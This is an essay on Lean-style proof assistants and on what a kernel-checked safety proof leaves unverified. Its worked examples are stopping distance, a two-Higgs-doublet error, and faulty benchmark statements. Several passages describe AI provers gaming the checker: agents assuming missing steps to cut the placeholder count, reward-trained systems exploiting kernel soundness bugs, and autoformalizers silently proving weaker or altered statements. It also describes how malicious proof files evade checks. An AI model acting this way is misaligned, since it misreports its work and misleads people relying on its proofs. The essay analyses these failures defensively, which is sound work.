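# Machine-checked proofs and the modeling assumptions they leave unchecked

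## Proof assistants, theorems and their assumptions

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. People state the theorem in a formal language and supply the proof. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are some of the best known. Mathematicians use them on arguments too long or too delicate for a referee to check. The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres both have machine-checked proofs. Engineers use proof assistants on software such as compilers and operating systems. AI systems now write many of the proofs. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) completed a Lean proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory in 63 days, and AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the resulting library (*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE*).

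Some researchers want to use proof assistants for AI safety, by proving that an AI system will never do certain harmful things. Such a proof would be about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A proof assistant cannot check whether that description is accurate.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Work begins with a formal statement, which is the theorem and every definition it uses, written in the proof assistant's language. The user then writes a proof script, mostly out of tactics, which are commands that each carry out one move, such as an induction or a rewriting by a known identity. Running the script produces a proof term, a complete record of the inference steps from premises to conclusion. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant that only checks proof terms, then accepts or rejects it. Because of this check, according to the Lean manual, a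 bug in a tactic cannot endanger the proof assistant's soundness. A proof guessed by a language model cannot endanger it either.

In *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare proof checking in Lean to cryptography, because in both a small trusted checker checks the results of a search that nobody needs to trust. They put Lean's reference kernel, which does the checking, at about 8,000 lines of code. Mathlib, the community's mathematics library, held 266,437 theorems in March 2026, and adding more does not enlarge the kernel.

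The claim "if p and q, then q and p" is a small example of how Lean checks a proof. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p on the left and a proof of q on the right. A proof of the whole claim is a function that takes any such pair and returns it with the halves swapped. The kernel determines that the function returns a proof of "q and p", checks that this matches the formal statement, and accepts the proof. If the function returned the pair unswapped, the result would be a proof of "p and q", which doesn't match the statement, so the kernel would reject it.

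The function turns proofs of the premises into a proof of the conclusion, but proves neither p nor q itself. All theorems with premises work this way. As Coretto (2026) writes in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, "What the kernel certifies is a conditional". The general form is "if H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ, then C", where each H is a hypothesis, a condition written into the theorem that must hold before the theorem applies to a case.

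### A theorem about stopping distance

Take a car that drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take hold after a delay of at most t, during which it does not speed up, and from then on it slows at a rate of at least a until it stands still. During the delay it covers at most vt. Under braking, each metre takes at least 2a off the square of the speed, so the speed reaches zero within v²/(2a). The car therefore stops within

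vt + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s before braking and a deceleration of 5 m/s², needs 1 + 10 = 11 m to stop, so it stops before reaching an obstacle 12 m away. If rain reduces the deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 1 + 100/6 m, about 17.7 m, and hits the obstacle at almost 6 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this car on this road because it assumes a deceleration of at least 5 m/s².

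In Lean, slightly simplified and without the proof, the example could look like this:

```
structure Car where
  speed : ℝ
  delay : ℝ
  decel : ℝ

def Car.distance (c : Car) : ℝ :=
  c.speed * c.delay + c.speed ^ 2 / (2 * c.decel)

theorem stops_within_11 (c : Car)
    (h₀ : 0 ≤ c.speed) (h₁ : c.speed ≤ 10)
    (h₂ : c.delay ≤ 0.1) (h₃ : 5 ≤ c.decel) :
    c.distance ≤ 11
```

The statement is false without the hypothesis h₀, even though h₀ looks too obvious to write down. A car with a speed of −100 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s² satisfies the other three hypotheses, and the formula then gives 990 m. Anyone who tries to prove the statement without h₀ gets stuck and finds out why.

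Much of the everyday value of proof assistants comes from exposing conditions that written proofs leave unstated. Coretto formalized five classical results of statistics and counted 32 conditions with mathematical content that the proofs needed. The textbooks and papers stated 22 of these, left 9 implicit, and lacked the last one entirely. In that case, a standard proof uses a law of large numbers that holds at each fixed value of a parameter, but applies it at a value that depends on the data. The theorem still holds, by a known repair to the proof. Coretto chose the five results to show how formalization exposes such conditions, so the proportions are weak evidence about statistics as a whole.

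However, a proof assistant reveals only the conditions that the derivation uses. The derivation for the car uses the number 5 but nothing about rain, tyres or asphalt, so formalizing it will not reveal any assumptions about them.

### Where a premise can sit

In the listing, the premise that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² is an explicit hypothesis. The author could have put it in an axiom, a definition or a field of a structure instead, and the kernel would still have accepted the file.

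An axiom is a statement that an author declares without proof and that every later proof importing it may use. An axiom that every `Car` has a deceleration of at least 5 would make h₃ unnecessary, but it would also make the file inconsistent. Anyone can still build a `Car` with a deceleration of 3, which contradicts the axiom, and every statement follows from a contradiction, including that the car stops in no distance at all. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives a shorter example, a file that postulates a falsehood and derives 2 = 5 from it. A false hypothesis does less damage, since it only makes the theorem inapplicable.

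Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. In ordinary mathematics the list contains at most three standard axioms, and a step that the author skipped with the placeholder `sorry` also shows up there. The list does not include the theorem's own hypotheses, so a theorem can assume more than the list shows. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, gives an example. The paper proves that ZF, a standard system of set theory, is consistent, and the proof needs the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. Lean users normally get this law from one of the three standard axioms, which then appears on the list. Carneiro makes the law a hypothesis of the theorem instead, so Lean reports no axioms at all.

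Assuming a hypothesis in a theorem's statement is not deceptive, because anyone can read it there. Jin (2026), in *A Lean 4 Verification Report for Completing the Arakawa–Moreau Conjecture*, is just as open about a bigger case. The proof relies on much published algebra that has not yet been formalized, and Jin supplies these results as parameters of the theorems. The axiom list shows no extra axioms, but Jin warns that it does not certify that the supplied results are true.

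Definitions are harder to audit. The listing above defines `Car.distance` as the formula vt + v²/(2a), so the theorem proves only arithmetic about that formula. The physics of braking, which a reader would most want proved, is assumed in the definition. A stronger version would describe the car's position over time and derive the formula from that. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in their own project. Their source paper equates a sum over the edges of a graph with a matrix expression, but an early draft of the Lean code defined the sum as that expression, which made the equation true by definition. They fixed this by proving the equation from the sum over the edges.

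The last place an assumption can be is in a field of a structure. A structure such as `Car` is a record with named entries, and an entry can hold a proof as well as a number. If `Car` has a fourth field, `grip : 5 ≤ decel`, h₃ again becomes unnecessary, because whoever builds a `Car` has to supply the proof and every theorem about a `Car` may use it. The car on the wet road, which was previously a `Car` that failed a hypothesis, is then not a `Car` at all, and a reader who looks only at the theorem will see no condition on the brakes. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, has a checklist for formal statements that includes an item on hidden extra assumptions in bundled structures.

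So `#print axioms` covers one of the four places, and somebody has to read the other three. Lu and colleagues report that on 29 April 2026 their project had only one `sorry` left, yet 114 of its 283 target statements were still not fully formalized. Agents could make a file compile by assuming the missing step, which reduced the number of placeholders each time.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing that something meets its specification, a formal description of how a system must behave. Validation means gathering evidence that the specification fits the real need and that the model fits the real system.

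For the car, "stops within 11 m" is a specification. The requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world, is closer to "nobody gets hurt". Verification means proving the theorem, and it is finished when the kernel accepts the proof. Validation means braking on wet asphalt and on worn tyres, timing the delay, and asking whether stopping short of a stationary object is good enough when the obstacle may be a running child. It can produce more or less evidence, but it is never complete. Validation tests modeling assumptions, which are claims that a formal object correctly represents a real system, environment or goal. One such assumption is that this car slows at 5 m/s² or more on this road.

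Writers on proof assistants make a similar but not identical distinction. Freer and Subramanian separate whether the proof matches the stated theorem from whether the stated theorem matches what its author meant, and they call the danger of a mismatch in the second case "specification risk". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same separation. Despite the word "validating" in its title, the checks it recommends are verification, up to running a proof through several independently written kernels. Both sources compare the stated theorem only with what its author meant. But an author can mean "at least 5 m/s²", write exactly that, and be wrong about the road, so validation has to cover that mistake as well.

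Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules. According to Freer and Subramanian, its proofs are about a 1,700-line model in Lean, while customers run a separate 15,700-line program in Rust. The proofs apply to the Rust program only if it behaves like the model. For evidence that it does, Amazon compares the two on 100 million tests every night.

### What must hold for a safety proof to reach a deployed system

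Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, ask what is still open after a program has been proved safe. They call a program safe if it never violates its specification, for any input and any number of steps. A proof can cover all of these cases, which no finite set of tests can do. It usually relies on an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step, and rules out a violation.

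The car's invariant is that, from the moment the brakes take hold, the gap to the obstacle is at least v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is the deceleration assumed in the proof. First, this holds at the start if the obstacle was far enough away. Second, it continues to hold because each metre driven under braking takes a metre off the gap and at least a metre off v²/(2a). Third, the gap cannot fall below zero while the invariant holds. Each check concerns a single state or moment, but together they cover every drive that satisfies the hypotheses. On the wet road the second check fails because, with a set at 5 and real brakes that give 3, a metre of driving takes only 0.6 m off v²/(2a).

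Kang and Kim name four conditions that a proof does not establish, even when the checker has accepted it. If any of these conditions fails, the deployed system may still be unsafe.

The checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts only valid derivations. But it is a program, and people have found bugs in such programs.

The theory in which the proof takes place must be consistent. For safety statements of this form, consistency is also enough to make a proved statement true. Suppose the theory proves a program safe, but some input leads to a violation after a finite number of steps. Running the program that far would confirm the violation, and the theory can prove the outcome of any such finite computation. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it is not, so it would be inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of the relevant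 strength proves its own consistency, so consistency remains an assumption. Every proof in the theory relies on this same assumption, which logicians have studied for a century.

The definitions must be adequate. If the formal definition of a violation leaves out some kind of harm, the statement "no violation ever occurs" can be true and still fall short of what people mean by safety.

Finally, the link from the model to the real system, which Kang and Kim call the schema, must be adequate. The schema specifies which real events and channels the model's symbols stand for. If it is wrong, the real machine can be unsafe even if the program is proved safe.

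Mathematics also needs the first three, but not the fourth. Kang and Kim's reason is that the Riemann zeta function "is not deployed anywhere". Jin's report is consistent with this, even though some of its hypotheses only connect abstract stand-ins in the Lean code to the algebraic objects of the original paper. Those objects are also mathematical, so a longer formalization could prove the connection, whereas no one can use Lean to prove a physical fact, such as that a road is dry.

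Kang and Kim add that proofs can share everything except the schema, which each deployed system tests anew. That seems right for the checker and the theory but too optimistic for the definitions. Thousands of theorems share Mathlib's definition of a limit, whereas a new kind of AI system will usually need its own definition of a violation, with no history of use. The line between the last two conditions is also not sharp, since the formal definition of a violation falls under the third and the choice of which real events count as one falls under the fourth.

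In their account, the schema is not a premise of the proof. With a physical system, an author can state part of the schema as a premise. The hypothesis h₃ does this for the brakes, and an engineer who reads it knows what to measure and when the theorem no longer applies. Other parts of the schema stay outside the file, such as the assumption that `c.speed` is the speed of the car and not of its wheels. The two speeds differ as soon as the wheels lock.

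## What acceptance by the checker establishes

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the proof term is a correct derivation of one formal statement from its hypotheses and the axioms that `#print axioms` lists. For `stops_within_11`, this means that every `Car` that meets the four hypotheses has a `distance` of at most 11.

Acceptance establishes this only if two of Kang and Kim's four conditions hold. The kernel must have no soundness bug that lets it accept an invalid proof, and the theory it implements must be consistent.

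### Errors of inference

If those conditions hold, an accepted proof contains no errors of inference, however its author found it. A human referee cannot guarantee this, because referees skim steps that look routine and tend to trust authors with a good record. The kernel checks every step and has no information about the author.

This matters more when AI writes the proofs, because a language model can produce a great many arguments and write the wrong ones as fluently as the right ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding Astra's ten results would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. Astra then wrote a Lean proof for each. People cannot referee proofs as fast as such models produce them, but a kernel can check them. A model that is wrong 99 times in 100 is still useful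 if the kernel rejects the wrong proofs.

Authors can now use the same method on their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model can follow.

Formalization can also find errors that readers have missed for years. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found one in a widely cited physics paper from 2006. The paper is about an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics with two Higgs fields in place of one. The model's potential V gives an energy for every pair of field values, and physicists call it stable if a single number c lies below all of these energies. In suitable variables,

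V = r·J₂(k) + r²·J₄(k),

where r > 0 measures the overall size of the fields and k is a vector of three numbers with length at most 1. The 2006 paper claimed that V is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

For any one k, this condition gives a lower bound, because V as a function of r is then either a parabola that opens upwards or a line that never goes below zero. But the bound can vary with k, and stability requires one bound that works for every k.

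Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)². It meets the condition, since J₄ is zero only where k₁ = 1, and there the limit on length forces k₂ to be 0. For k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), the lowest value of V over all r is −cot²(θ/2)/4, which is about −100 at θ = 0.1 and about −10,000 at θ = 0.01. This minimum falls without limit as θ approaches 0, so the potential is unstable.

To prove the 2006 claim in Lean, one must supply a single c that works for every k, but the condition provides only a separate c for each k. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that the counterexample meets the condition and is unstable.

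As far as Tooby-Smith could tell, nobody had reported the error in twenty years. It probably did little practical damage, because it affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many authors use a simpler test that the error does not affect. Tooby-Smith fears that many other physics papers contain similar errors. One case cannot show how common they are, but Tooby-Smith had picked this paper because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong.

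### The three withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included proof repairs and corrected statements.

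Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof and that around 45% of manuscripts had some Lean code.

The three withdrawals are weak statistical evidence that Lean prevents errors, because they all came from a single error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error would more likely than not have occurred among those even if formalization prevented nothing.

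The better argument is that the kernel rejects a derivation with a wrong sign because some step no longer follows. The two dependent papers could have imported the theorem they needed only with a `sorry` or an extra axiom, either of which would have appeared on the axiom list.

A wrong sign in a definition, however, can get past the kernel. Suppose the stopping-distance file defines `Car.distance` as vt − v²/(2a). The statement "at most 11" is then easier to prove, because vt is at most 1 and subtracting v²/(2a) only makes the total smaller. The kernel accepts the proof, although the formula is nonsense as a stopping distance.

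### Soundness bugs in 2026

The clearest sign of a soundness bug is an accepted proof of `False`, Lean's standard false statement, from which every other statement follows.

An AI-assisted search in March 2026 found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The search did not rule out soundness faults in Lean's kernel. Between 22 July and 14 September, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness faults, most of them in the kernel.

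Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). To exploit it, someone had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so the bug added little danger.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and free of any `sorry`. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's file gives no reason to doubt the conjecture, because it used a kernel bug and contained no real counterexample. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*,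 the kernel was missing a check when it handled one complicated kind of definition. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have caught the bad definition, but the file sent it directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the 10 August release, lists both of these fixes, three more for soundness faults, and some extra checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) adds three more fixes from September. Two of the faults were in the kernel, and the third was in the part of Lean that manages memory while programs run. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models. Triggering each fault required deliberately constructed input, so they matter for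 proofs from an untrusted source but not for people who only compile their own work.

That is reassuring for a mathematician who wants a true theorem, but less so for proofs by an AI system trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted, because exploiting a soundness bug earns the same reward as a valid proof. The Xena post still rejects the conclusion that Lean code means little. It recommends running some tests on AI-generated code before trusting it, and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release.

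The count of eight faults is also hard to interpret because it partly reflects how intensively people and models searched in those weeks. A kernel that nobody had searched would have had fewer known faults without being safer.

### Defences against a bad proof

The list from `#print axioms` does not protect against soundness bugs, since a proof that exploits one needs no extra axiom. A malicious Lean file can also tamper with what the user sees, because it can contain programs that run while Lean processes it.

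Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, deals with this tampering. Someone trusted first writes the formal statement in a separate file. Comparator compiles the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which should keep programs in the proof file from reaching the checker. It then exports the result as plain data and checks that the theorem, including the definitions its statement uses, matches the trusted version and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. If so, a kernel outside the sandbox checks the exported proof. An author therefore cannot get a proof accepted by quietly proving an easier theorem.

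The final check still depends on a kernel. Of the five soundness faults in the August list, two could get past comparator, including the one behind the Collatz file. The defence against both is to run a second kernel that somebody else wrote from scratch.

The most widely used alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did not have the bug in Lean's official kernel, but an older version still accepted the Collatz file. According to the postmortem, that version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and its developers had fixed a week before the Lean report. The file combined the two bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone checking possibly malicious proofs keep both programs up to date.

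Independent kernels work best against accidental errors. If two kernels each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only one in a million. This calculation fails if one kernel copies code from the other. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the Collatz bug because its developers had ported that part of the code from the official kernel. The calculation also fails if an author deliberately searches for bugs. The author then has to find a bug in each kernel and combine them in one file, so another kernel adds work but does not make success a thousand times less likely.

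A second kernel gave partial protection against the September bugs. Nanoda caught the invalid proofs that used one of the kernel bugs, and the memory fault could not affect it because it does not run on Lean's runtime. But it accepted an invalid proof that used the remaining bug. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected that proof, which is a reason to use more than two kernels. Running another kernel takes little time. In the test results on Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a newer kernel written from scratch checked all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes.

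Researchers can also try to prove a kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs for parts of Lean's kernel, and the work had already exposed one soundness bug. A complete proof would show that the kernel follows the rules of Lean's theory, but not whether those rules are consistent.

### Consistency of the theory

The Lean developers attribute the Collatz bug to the implementation, not the underlying theory. If the theory were inconsistent, even a kernel with no bugs would accept a proof of `False`, and so would every independent kernel that followed the same rules.

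Suppose a theory T is consistent, can describe computations, and has proofs that a program can check. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when T has no proof of G. If T did prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking that proof is a finite computation. But this would amount to proving that G is false, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore T has no proof of G.

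That argument is elementary enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do. A proof in T of T's consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but the proof then relies on the stronger theory's consistency. For example, Carneiro proved in Lean that ZF is consistent. This result also implies that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove the consistency of Lean's theory, so Lean users assume somewhat more than ZF.

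Proofs on paper rely on an assumption of the same kind. Mathematicians usually take set theory as their foundation, and a contradiction there would undermine a theorem's handwritten proof as well as its Lean proof. Many theorems could still be proved because they need very little of the foundation. The stopping-distance theorem uses only addition, multiplication, division and order on the real numbers. The theory of those operations is too weak for Gödel's argument to apply, and logicians have proved it consistent by elementary means. Proofs about programs that can run for any number of steps also need the whole numbers, and Gödel's argument applies once those are added to the theory.

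### How this risk compares with the others

The kernel and the theory pose very little risk when whoever wrote the proof wanted it to be valid. The risk is larger when the proof comes from a capable AI system that gains from cheating, but checking the proof with comparator and several up-to-date kernels greatly reduces it. When someone finds a kernel bug, one repair fixes it for every project, and users can recheck their old proofs with the new version.

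Other faults are more common and harder to detect. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post quoted in theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The kernel correctly accepted proofs of other statements, so a better kernel would accept them too.

A safety proof can be a valid derivation even if it uses a wrong definition or an inaccurate model. Repairing the checker's kernel would not correct the definition or model, because the repair only changes which derivations the kernel accepts.

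## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A formal statement is faithful if it makes the same claim as the informal statement it is supposed to express. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) require it to state exactly the same theorem under the same definitions, without adding assumptions or dropping conditions. Lean cannot check this because the informal statement is in English. Matching the formal statement against a model answer doesn't work either, because one informal statement can have several faithful versions in Lean, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) points out. For example, "n is even" can become "n = 2k for some whole number k" or "n leaves remainder 0 on division by 2". Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and judge whether it is faithful.

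### Ways to get a statement wrong

One example is the fact that every finite, nonempty set S of real numbers has a largest element. In the table, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and ⟹ separates the hypotheses from the conclusion.

| Fault | Formal statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | S finite, S ≠ ∅ ⟹ ∃x∈S ∀y∈S, y ≤ x | True, and what was meant |
| Wrong definition | The same, but with "finite" defined as "bounded" | False: the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 have no largest |
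| Dropped condition | S finite ⟹ ∃x∈S ∀y∈S, y ≤ x | False: the empty set has no elements |
| Added condition | S finite, S ≠ ∅, S ⊆ {0, 1} ⟹ ∃x∈S ∀y∈S, y ≤ x | True, but about only three sets |
| Reversed quantifiers | S finite, S ≠ ∅ ⟹ ∀y∈S ∃x∈S, y ≤ x | True of every set: choose x = y |
| Contradictory hypotheses | S finite, S ≠ ∅, ∀x∈S ∃y∈S, y > x ⟹ ∃x∈S ∀y∈S, y ≤ x | True, because no such S exists |
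| Trivially true conclusion | S finite, S ≠ ∅ ⟹ ∃x∈S ∀y∈S, x ≤ x | True of every nonempty set |

Among these faults, a false statement is much easier to notice than one that is true but weaker than the original. Anyone who tries to prove a false statement gets stuck, as with the stopping-distance theorem without h₀, but the kernel accepts a proof of the weaker statement and nothing looks wrong. The extreme case is a vacuous theorem, which is true for a trivial reason, such as having hypotheses that can never all hold.

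A wrong definition can also make a theorem vacuous. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, gives the example of an early definition that called a polynomial odd if all its coefficients were odd. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any theorem that assumed a polynomial was odd in this sense was vacuous.

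Dropping a condition from a theorem's conclusion can weaken the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) discusses a textbook exercise about groups with 312 elements. The task is to find a normal subgroup of a certain kind for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version omitted the condition that p is a prime dividing 312, so one can choose p = 1. The subgroup then contains only the identity, which makes it normal in every group.

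Contradictions among hypotheses can be hard to see. Another of their examples is an olympiad problem about an infinite periodic word whose smallest period is N. The Lean version expressed "smallest" as "no number below N is a period". Zero is below N and counts as a period, because shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so the hypotheses could never all hold. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print an AI model's proof, which derives the contradiction and concludes the theorem from it without mentioning ubiquitous subwords, the subject of the problem.

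### Faults in published benchmarks

Developers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems stated in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan these statements for known hazards. One hazard is subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean defines 5 − 7 as 0. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b, it tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses and reports a finding if it fails. Other checkers look for a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its hypotheses. The checkers reported 4,833 findings across 10,318 entries in 13 released versions of five benchmarks. For 398 of these findings, they produced a machine-checkable certificate that the entry is defective.

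Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of one benchmark, miniF2F, so a single fault can count several times. Most findings are only warnings, and 42 of the 55 that the researchers labelled by hand pointed to a real problem. Of the certified findings, 199 (half) are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and 79 are counterexamples.

The checkers also miss many faults because they never compare the Lean statement with the English one. They certified at most five faults in either of the two versions of ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate problems. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 ProofNet formalizations, found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful without being false. Together these make up 56% of the audited formalizations, and researchers had used the benchmark for years to measure progress.

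Such faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Scores on ProofNet fell after statements that had been too weak were corrected.

### Errors in automatic formalization

AI systems now write many formal statements as well as proofs. Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, gave Harmonic's prover Aristotle 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle produced a complete proof that Lean accepted for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formalizations were correct. So for at least 30% of the problems, about 250, the checked proof was of something other than the problem. One problem was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in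 exactly one way, using both pans of a scale. Aristotle proved that a way exists but not that it is unique. For another problem, it proved some auxiliary lemmas but never stated the main theorem.

Rivin was promoting a competing pipeline, with a reported accuracy of 97.4%, and does not explain how anyone judged correctness. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, though the examples are easy to check and other tests found similar problems. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of automatic formalizations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) had AI systems formalize olympiad problems and then prove them. Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for formalizing and 69% for proving, which would give a combined rate of about 67% if failures were independent. The actual rate was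 about 36%, and much of the gap came from mismatches between the formal and informal statements.

Research mathematics is harder still. Jana and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best agent's Lean code compiled for 61.8% of statements but had the right meaning for only 11.2%. On their own benchmark, the coding agent Claude Code got 41.9% right within four attempts, and 79.8% with their system as an add-on. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has formalized, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the code but that people still need to verify the statements.

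One cause of these errors is that the systems keep editing until the code compiles. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so that the dimensions no longer matched. The faithful translation did not compile, so the tool corrected the mistake, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

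The translation into a formal statement is least reliable when the original claim is wrong, which is bad for safety work. If an engineer asks for a proof of a false safety claim, the most useful answer is that the claim is false. A system that keeps adjusting the formal statement until it gets a proof may instead return a true claim that is nearly the same as the original.

### How mathematicians catch such errors

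In January 2026, contributors to a project on the prime number theorem needed an inequality with the term n^(3/2). GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote the Lean version, and AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, proved it very quickly. But in the Lean version, 3/2 was a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 1, so the term was really n^1. For n = 10,000, that gives 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) says he was probably at fault for not reviewing the statement carefully enough, since it compiled and "looked" right. A contributor spotted the mistake, and the project reopened the task with a corrected statement.

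Tao adds that a person might have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy, and that the project would eventually have found the error when somebody tried to use the lemma. If the formal statement of a lemma needed for a theorem is too strong, it is false and nobody can prove it. If it is too weak, the proof of the theorem fails at the step that needs it. If it is vacuous, nobody can supply its hypotheses.

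Tao's condition is that the project has stated its final theorems correctly. No later proof uses those theorems, so people have to check them by reading them. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman (2026) asked on the Lean forum about a claimed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A famous open question at the time was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. Other members looked in a public repository for the formal statement that the proof was said to use, and found that it was badly broken.

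The statement had two alternatives, that smooth solutions last forever or that they break down. To last forever, a solution needed an end time equal to infinity, which was impossible because the definitions made the end time a real number. A breakdown required a solution that no other solution outlasts. But the definitions let anyone choose the region the fluid occupies, even the empty region, where every equation holds because there is no point at which it could fail. One could therefore always build a longer-lasting "solution" there. The repository's author had given the region a default value, apparently believing that this ruled out other choices. Within four hours of the first criticism in the thread, Mirek Olšák posted a short Lean file that "solved" the problem by exploiting these mistakes.

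OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) later presented a real solution, in which a smooth flow breaks down. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean proof uses the statement from that collection, changing only things like notation and imports. So people other than the prover's developers wrote the statement.

Jason Rute wrote in the forum thread that the community would quickly scrutinize any Lean proof of a Millennium problem, but that he worried more about "the little theorems". In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion Rute (2025) had started a few days earlier, Timothy Chow made a similar point about an ordinary theorem in a preprint. He wrote that even if the author is cooperative, an average referee will find it very hard to confirm that the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the text.

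Faster formalization could weaken both safeguards. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but warn against formalizing everything as quickly as possible. They think such an effort would more likely than not do lasting damage if done poorly.

### Whether a safety theorem gets the same scrutiny

By default, a safety theorem's formal statement gets less scrutiny. The theorem is the last in its chain, so no later proof will fail to compile if it is too weak. Its conclusion is used instead in a decision to deploy a system. Nobody has to prove in Lean that the hypotheses hold for a real case, so a vacuous theorem can go unnoticed. Few people are likely to have used or read the theorem's definitions, and those who know the system best may work for the company that wants to deploy it. This applies equally to a theorem about brakes and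 to Lean code said to express AI alignment.

However, authors can give a theorem some of the missing use themselves. They can prove that at least one concrete case meets all the hypotheses, which shows that the theorem is not vacuous. For `stops_within_11`, the earlier example of a car at 10 m/s on a dry road meets them. Its stopping distance is exactly 11 m, so no smaller bound would be true. A test lemma stating that this car's distance equals 11 would expose the wrong sign discussed earlier, because the formula vt − v²/(2a) gives −9.

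Such tests cover only the cases that somebody thinks of. They would not reveal an extra hypothesis that the test car happens to satisfy, such as a speed of at least 9 m/s. Finding it would take a test with a slower car or a reader who asks why the condition is there.

### What it takes to review a statement

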